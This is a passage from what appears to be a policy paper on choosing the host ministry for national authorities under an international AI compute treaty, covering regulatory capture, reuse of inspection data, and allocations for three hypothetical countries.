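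Carrigan's argument is weaker on leasing, which was the work that most resembled promotion and which the agency had deliberately joined with safety in one closely connected programme. Here he puts more weight on outside pressure. In *Reform in Real Time*, he counted the congressional hearings at which the agency's staff testified. Between 1982 and 1995, 22 of them dealt substantially with offshore regulation. Over the next 14 years only one did, and it was mostly about drilling on land. Presidents of both parties wanted more offshore drilling, and by early 2010 more Americans told pollsters they would put energy production ahead of the environment than the reverse.

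The reorganisation took until October 2011. According to Carrigan, it did little to change how the staff of the three new agencies worked together. Public opinion had largely returned to its earlier trend within a year of the spill, and by 2012 the government was again offering oil companies most of the promising areas offshore.

The interior secretary created the agency in 1982 because the previous tax collector, the US Geological Survey, was a scientific body that had neglected the job. A commission estimated that the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An AI safety institute could make a similar mistake as host, because researchers who want to test new models may pay little attention to late chip reports.

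### Technology ministries that want data centres

Several ministries that might host an AI authority are in a similar position to Japan's industry ministry. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology looks for sites for new data centres and also runs the AI Security Institute. The US Department of Commerce, which escorts chemical inspectors, has had a programme to promote American AI exports since 2025. In Ireland, the minister for enterprise is the single point of contact under the AI Act and is also responsible for the agency that attracts foreign investment.

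A minister may spend two years persuading a company to build a data centre worth £10 billion. If officials in the same ministry then find that the company has left part of it out of the register, they have to tell the minister that the investor should be reported abroad. They may instead give the company another month to explain, even if nobody has ordered them to ignore the omission.

Moving the authority to another ministry would prevent this conversation. Carrigan's findings suggest that it would do less to restrain a prime minister who wants the investment as much as the technology minister does, and who can cut the authority's budget or appoint a more accommodating head. A fixed term for the head and a budget set for several years would give some protection, as would a legal duty to report discrepancies to the inspectorate without asking a minister first.

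Separation would also deprive the authority of some information. The officials who help a company find land and electricity know about a data centre long before its first chips arrive. The model statute by Tanzman and Kellman solves this problem for chemicals with a clause, taken from Finnish law, that entitles the supervising authorities to obtain the information they need from other offices. An AI authority with this right and a secrecy rule like Canada's could see the investment files, while the investment officials could not see the company's declarations.

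Even an independent regulator may fail to win other governments' trust. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies for the whole EU, because their European headquarters are in Dublin. The law makes it independent of ministers, but regulators in other countries often accused it of leniency. In December 2020, it proposed to fine WhatsApp at most €50 million. The other regulators objected, their joint board issued a binding decision in 2021, and the final fine was €225 million. The other countries did not have to trust the Irish regulator completely, because they could overrule it. Under an AI treaty, other governments would rely on the inspectorate in a similar way, and the host's independence would matter most where the inspectors couldn't check for themselves.

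### Reuse of inspection findings

A company that trusts the host with its secrets may still worry about what other officials could do with them. Tanzman and Kellman ask whether prosecutors may use chemical inspections to begin unrelated criminal cases, and they leave the answer to each country. In their example, officials could compare the production a company declares under the convention with what it reports to the tax office.

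The same comparison would be easy with chips. Suppose a company declares 5,000 H100s to the national authority but has told the tax office about only 3,000. The difference is worth over $60 million at the price assumed in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the company expects the tax office to see the register, it has a good reason to declare only 3,000 to the national authority too. Other governments care much more about the 2,000 undeclared chips than about the tax, so on this point their interests are closer to the company's than to the tax office's.

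Copyright might worry AI developers even more. The draft requires a company to hand over all its training data before a large run. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. After that, a developer would want to be certain that no court could order the national authority to release its files.

One argument for allowing some reuse is that an inspector might find evidence that a company's model is about to help somebody poison a water supply, and few people would want the authority to keep that secret. Canada's secrecy rule makes an exception for public safety emergencies. Ordinary crimes are a harder case. If officials ignore a fraud they have seen, the treaty gives companies a protection that ordinary citizens don't have. A legislature could forbid routine sharing with the tax office and the police but let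 a judge release evidence of a serious crime.

Countries also differ on whether people must answer questions that could incriminate them. In Germany, a person may refuse. Under the New Zealand clause that Tanzman and Kellman adopt in their model, a person has to answer, but prosecutors can't use a self-incriminating statement against that person in any criminal trial except one for perjury. The New Zealand rule seems better for a treaty, because a data centre manager would have to tell an inspector what 300 undeclared chips were doing.

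The New Zealand clause would not reassure a company completely. It requires people to provide documents as well as answers, but protects only a "statement", so a training log that existed before the inspection may be usable in court. It applies to criminal trials, so it would not stop a tax demand or a copyright lawsuit. It also protects the person who speaks, and the company itself may have no such right. American courts, for example, don't allow companies to withhold documents on the ground of self-incrimination. Canada's ban on passing on information would therefore help companies more.

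No study appears to have measured how the fear of reuse varies with the host, so the ratings in this table are inferences from the powers and duties each kind of host usually has.

| Host | Reuse a company would probably fear most | Likely fear | Legal limit that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Giving another government more than the treaty requires, in return for a favour | Moderate | Disclosure only where the treaty requires it, with notice to the company |
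| Regulator | A case under another law that the same office enforces | High | A ban on use for other purposes, and separate staff |
| Industry ministry | Use of the company's plans in decisions on subsidies or contracts | Moderate | A ban on access by investment officials |
| AI safety institute | Enforcement based on the results of voluntary tests | Low at first, higher if it must report violations | Separate files for tests and declarations |
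| Security agency | Secret use for intelligence or criminal investigations | High | A ban that an outside judge with a security clearance can check |

The rating for regulators depends on their other work. Luxembourg has provisionally chosen its data protection commission under the AI Act. If such a body also received a company's training data under a treaty, it might find personal information in the data and open a privacy case against the company. A nuclear safety regulator that took on AI would have far fewer laws to enforce against a software company.

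A foreign ministry has few powers to punish a company at home, which should reduce companies' fear that their declarations will lead to unrelated prosecutions. But the tax office could ask any ministry for its files, so the ban on using declarations for other purposes would have to cover every host. A security agency's promise to follow the ban would be the hardest to verify, because a company might never learn that an investigation had begun with its declaration.

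National law also can't control what foreign inspectors remember when they go home. American law partly addresses this problem through the 1998 act that implements the CWC, which lets a company sue the US government for damage caused by the wrongful acts of OPCW inspectors. A similar right would give a government a financial reason to supervise inspectors carefully, but money might not compensate for the loss of a model's weights, and the payments could be too large for some governments to accept.

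### Regulators under a ruling party

The rule in Article 8(2) assumes that a regulator can resist the promoters. In China, the Communist Party directs both, so a regulator with its own statute and head would still follow the party's instructions. In 2020, for example, China's securities regulator helped to halt the share sale of Ant Group, a powerful financial company, after its founder had publicly criticised financial regulation. The regulator apparently acted because the party leadership wanted it to.

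China's nuclear industry offers some evidence that a regulator can be competent without being independent of the Communist Party. The National Nuclear Safety Administration is part of the environment ministry, and the China Atomic Energy Authority, which deals with the IAEA, belongs to the industry ministry's system. Neither is independent of the party, but both have worked with international inspectors or reviewers for years, and China has built dozens of reactors without a known serious accident. On this argument, because China almost certainly wouldn't make its AI authority fully independent, a treaty should instead ask for qualified staff, open records and outside checks, which China might provide.

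The argument is stronger for safety than for treaty compliance. A reactor accident would hurt the Chinese leadership, so it has its own reasons to want a capable safety regulator, but it might see an advantage in hiding a training run. Because China is a recognised nuclear weapon state, the IAEA can inspect only the civil facilities that China has offered. These inspections show that the Chinese bodies can receive visitors competently, but not whether they would reveal something the leadership wanted to hide. China also stopped sending the IAEA its voluntary annual figures on civil plutonium after the report for 2016, which suggests that its openness depends on what the leadership finds useful.

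Party control may be more helpful against companies and local officials. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments in industrial provinces under-reported emissions or interfered with monitoring equipment to protect their factories. The central government then sent its own inspection teams. City officials who are proud of a local AI company might be equally reluctant to report it, so a Chinese host would need staff who could enter a data centre without going through the local government.

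Other states' trust in a Chinese host would depend mainly on who might want to cheat. A host with the party's support could be quite effective against a company or a province, but no arrangement of Chinese ministries would stop the national leadership, and other states would then have to rely on the inspectorate and their own intelligence. A determined leadership could also put pressure on an independent regulator in a democracy, though courts, journalists and opposition politicians would make such pressure harder to keep secret.

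### What AI companies have asked for

There is little direct evidence on which ministry AI companies would prefer as host, because nobody has offered them a treaty with inspectors. Their public statements concern domestic regulation or international bodies in general.

In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the most powerful AI projects might eventually need an international authority like the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems. They wanted it to focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. They didn't discuss national authorities, but their wish for a narrow purpose is consistent with the fear that inspectors would collect information for one reason and use it for another.

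In an October 2024 letter, more than 60 companies and other organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked Congress to give the American AI safety institute a permanent legal basis. This is the best evidence that large developers like dealing with a technical body. But the institute could not fine them or enter their buildings, so the letter doesn't show that they would want it as an enforcer.

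The chemical industry is an imperfect guide to how AI companies might react to a treaty. The main American chemical manufacturers' association helped prepare the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and supported its ratification in 1997. The association had pressed for protection of trade secrets, and its members stood to lose trade if the United States stayed outside, because the convention restricts chemical exports to countries that haven't joined. This suggests companies may accept a national authority if the law limits what it can disclose and the treaty protects their sales.

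AI companies would probably disagree about which ministry should host the authority. A cloud company that rents out chips has customers' secrets to protect and might prefer a regulator that already understands data centres. A developer with large defence contracts already has staff with security clearances, so it might be comfortable with a security agency. A small laboratory with 20 chips would have few dealings with either host and might care most about how long the paperwork takes.

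## How the answer changes with the country

According to the OPCW, one or two people in an existing ministry can act as the national authority if a state has no chemical weapons and little or no declarable industry. A state with a large industry, or with weapons to destroy, may need a standalone agency. An AI treaty would probably produce a similar range, but its largest authorities would have to be bigger than those for chemical weapons if inspectors lived at data centres. Keeping one escort for the inspectors on duty day and night takes about five officials, allowing for holidays and sickness, so a government with 20 such sites would need about 100 people for escorting alone.

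Three invented countries show how the choice of host might vary. All three have joined a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues, and they are labelled by the size of their AI industries. The large country has three frontier developers and 20 large data centres, four of them military. The medium-sized country has no frontier developer and eight large data centres, all owned by foreign companies. The small country has no frontier developer and no large data centres.

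### The large country

The large country should set up a new, independent regulator as its national authority, because most of the work is with companies and the industry, defence and foreign ministries each have a conflict of interest. Those conflicts would be strongest in this country, where the three developers are probably among the most valuable companies.

The regulator would keep the chip register, receive the training reports and escort inspectors at the 16 civilian data centres. The defence ministry would escort them at the four military ones and send its figures to a security-cleared team in the regulator. An AI safety institute would check training totals, but only as an adviser, to protect its voluntary access to models.

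As a host, the regulator is weakest on diplomatic accountability. If another government claimed that the country was hiding a training run at a military site, the regulator's head might never have seen the site, and the foreign minister would have to sign the reply. The government could still authorise the regulator's head to sign routine corrections.

A new agency also takes time to build. The government should therefore pass the law and start recruiting before it ratifies the treaty, because the 120 days for the first register would begin only when the treaty took effect.

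### The medium-sized country

Eight data centres would produce 32 quarterly returns a year, plus those from smaller clusters. That is too little paperwork to justify a new agency, so the medium-sized country should use its energy or telecommunications regulator, which already deals with the owners. Most of the new posts, about 40, would be for escorts. The industry ministry would be a poor choice because it may want another data centre built.

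Foreign ownership creates a problem that is less common in the large country. The owner of a data centre knows how many chips it rents out, but the customer training a model on them may be abroad. Suppose a developer in the large country declares a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s in the medium-sized country, which would take about six days at the speed the draft treaty assumes. If the data centre's records show that the developer used the chips at full load for 12 days, it may have done slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft prohibits. Neither government would notice unless the two authorities compared their figures.

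This host is weakest on expertise, because few people in a country without a frontier developer have trained a large model. It could borrow specialists. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening up the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He was talking about the safety of frontier models, so help with chip registers would probably need a separate agreement. An American company might also object to British officials reading its customers' logs. The regulator could avoid this by keeping the logs to itself and asking the officials only how to interpret such records.

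### The small country

The small country's authority could be one or two officials in the foreign ministry, since nearly all the work is correspondence. They might also handle the chemical weapons treaty. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* (2016), written for countries with very little nuclear material, notes that the officials responsible for safeguards often have other duties, such as radiation safety.

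A country with no large data centres may still have something to declare. AI chips often come in servers of eight, and three servers would exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A university or a bank could easily own that many, so officials would have to write to such organisations regularly. They would also need help from customs, because a trader could ship chips through the country's port to hide their destination.

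In a small country, the foreign ministry does worst on the test of legal reach. If a company put 500 chips in a warehouse, its two officials could not enter the building. The police could, provided the law made an undeclared cluster a crime. A company that wanted to hide a cluster might choose a small country because nobody there was looking for one.

A country with no data centres still needs a law, but it can be short. The OPCW has a list of minimum measures for states with no chemical weapons and no declarable plants. Besides trade controls and penalties, it includes criminal law that applies to citizens abroad and a legal basis for issuing further regulations. Under an AI treaty, the criminal law would cover an engineer who went abroad to work on a prohibited training run. The power to issue regulations would let the government add detailed rules when the first data centre was built,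 without waiting for a new act.

Nuclear safeguards show how a treaty can lighten the duties of such countries, and how it can go too far. According to the IAEA, more than 100 states with very little nuclear material have protocols that suspend many of the usual procedures as long as the states meet certain criteria. In 2024, the IAEA could draw conclusions about compliance for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the other 15 all had protocols based on the original text, which limits what the IAEA can establish. The IAEA had revised that text in 2005 so that states with such protocols would have to report what they held and could be inspected. An AI treaty could similarly excuse the small country from quarterly reports but keep the inspectorate's right to visit.

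The allocations for the three countries are:

| Function | Large country | Medium-sized country | Small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of the national authority | New independent regulator | Existing energy or telecommunications regulator | Foreign ministry |
| Routine contact with the inspectorate | Regulator | Regulator | Foreign ministry |
| Replies to accusations | Foreign minister | Foreign minister | Foreign minister |
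| Chip register and training reports | Regulator, with military figures from the defence ministry | Regulator | Foreign ministry, with help from customs |
| Enforcement | Regulator | Regulator | Police and customs |
| Escorting inspectors | Regulator, or the defence ministry at military sites | Regulator | Foreign ministry and police |
| Technical analysis | AI safety institute and the regulator's own engineers | Regulator, with borrowed specialists | Borrowed specialists when needed |
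| Weakest test of the host | Diplomatic accountability | Expertise | Legal reach |

### When one fact changes

If a frontier developer set up in the medium-sized country, the regulator should remain the host but would need more powers and staff. Before then, it would mostly have counted chips and compared records. Now it would have to receive the developer's code and training data and protect them from thieves and other government offices. It would also have to hire its own engineers, because a borrowed specialist working from London would struggle to judge every training run.

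The small country would have to change its host if the developer built a large data centre there. Two diplomats could not supervise such a company, and turning them into a regulator would take longer than giving the work to an existing one. The foreign ministry could keep the correspondence during the transition. The OPCW advises governments to review their measures regularly as circumstances change, and its suggested action plans last two or three years. That timescale is too slow for AI, because xAI built its first large cluster in Memphis in about four months in 2024. The law could instead require a review as soon as anyone applied for a grid connection above a certain size.

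Short-notice inspections would not justify a new host in any of the three countries, but each would need someone to answer the telephone at night. In the large country, a duty officer could send escorts already near the site. The medium-sized country's regulator might have engineers on call for power cuts or network failures, and could train some of them to receive inspectors. Two officials in the small country, each working 40 hours a week, could cover at most 80 of the week's 168 hours. Many foreign ministries have a 24-hour desk for citizens in trouble abroad. The desk's staff could take the call if they had written instructions, a police officer's number and, as the OPCW recommends for chemical plants, an up-to-date list of contacts at each declared site.

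A government might also transfer the supervision of models to a regional body, as EU countries have done for general-purpose models. Each country should still keep the same host for its national authority, because someone there would have to count chips and arrange access for inspectors. The medium-sized country would gain most, since the regional body could supply the expertise its regulator lacks. All three countries would need a law or agreement that let the regional body give its findings to the inspectorate. This arrangement has a precedent in the IAEA, which addresses its general guidance on safeguards to regional authorities as well as national ones. If the regional body later took over the chip register and the escorting of inspectors too, the medium-sized country's regulator would have little left to do, and the government could reasonably move the authority to the foreign ministry.

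The large country's institute might lose its staff. In July 2026, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the experts needed by the American institute, CAISI, could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In October, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

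If such an institute were the host, the national authority would lose its specialists and perhaps its leadership at the same time. In the large country, the regulator could keep working with its own engineers while it sought help from universities or foreign institutes. Half a dozen people who could recompute a training total would be enough to keep the declarations credible, though not to judge whether a model was dangerous. The host should therefore stay the same, but the government would have to rebuild the institute or find another source of advice.

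An institute can also lose its influence even if it keeps its staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the American institute as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but points out that nobody in the government or the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it. The large country could require its regulator to answer the institute's findings in writing. The regulator could still reject them, but would have to give a reason that parliament or a court could examine later.

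### What it costs to move an authority

Governments often move offices for reasons unrelated to how well the offices work. The UK's AI Security Institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Burnham, newly in office, broke up the department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute was to move to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector use of AI. A Labour peer explained that AI required a "strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre", Computer Weekly reported. The institute would be closer to the prime minister but would still share a department with officials who promote AI.

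The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Earlier mergers suggest he has a point. When Britain combined its foreign and international development departments in 2020, turnover almost doubled among staff at Grade 6, a fairly senior rank. Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* adds that the merger cost at least £24.7 million and that incompatible computer systems wasted time.

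The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* puts the direct cost of a new British department at £15 million or more, and the cost of lost productivity at up to £34 million. Dunton explains that the second figure assumes a fifth of the staff lose a fifth of their productivity for ten months. Moving a national authority would cost much less because it is far smaller than a department, but the move could affect everyone in it. If 100 officials each lost a fifth of their productivity for ten months, the authority would lose almost 17 years of one person's work. At least three chip registers would be due in those ten months.

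The effect of losing contacts is harder to measure. A company that wants to correct an error may no longer know whom to call, and an official in another country may find that her counterpart has left. Dunlop also warns in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that reorganisations create uncertainty for businesses and research institutions. Under a treaty, that uncertainty could spread to other governments. An inspectorate that received a late register from an unfamiliar address would not know whether the country was disorganised or hiding something.

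Legal continuity matters more for an authority with powers than for an advisory institute. Suppose the host ministry fined a company for hiding 300 chips, and the authority moved to another ministry while the company's appeal was still before a court. Unless the law named a successor, the company could argue that nobody had the right to defend the fine. The old ministry's permits and its promises to keep documents secret would raise similar questions.

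### What a statute can fix from the start

A well-written statute can prevent most of the legal damage when the authority moves to a new host. It can give the powers to an office rather than to the ministry around it, as Australia did, or let the government name a new host by regulation, as Ireland did. It can then provide that permits, notices, court cases and duties of secrecy pass automatically to the new host. If the duties of secrecy did not pass, a company's files could end up in a ministry that was free to use them for other purposes.

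The act could also forbid a transfer in the 30 days before a register is due, and require the old host to keep answering the inspectorate until the new one has confirmed that its telephones and computers work. The OPCW asks governments to tell it when a focal point changes. An AI authority should tell the inspectorate before the move, because a notice sent to an empty office could go unread for most of a 12-hour warning period.

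Staff should move with the office and keep their pay and security clearances. This wouldn't stop an engineer from taking a better-paid job, but it would remove one reason to leave. The OPCW also recommends that national authorities have a shared store of information and a procedure for passing on knowledge. An AI authority could assign two officials to each large data centre, so that when one resigned, the other would still know the site and its manager.

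A statute should allow the authority to move to another ministry, because the first choice of host may be wrong. Japan had good reason to take nuclear safeguards away from a ministry that promoted nuclear research, and the small country would need to move its authority if a large developer arrived. A reasonable compromise would let the government change the host by regulation, with parliament's approval and a published explanation of why new powers or more staff would not have solved the problem. Approval would take a few weeks, giving the old host time to submit the next chip register before the move.
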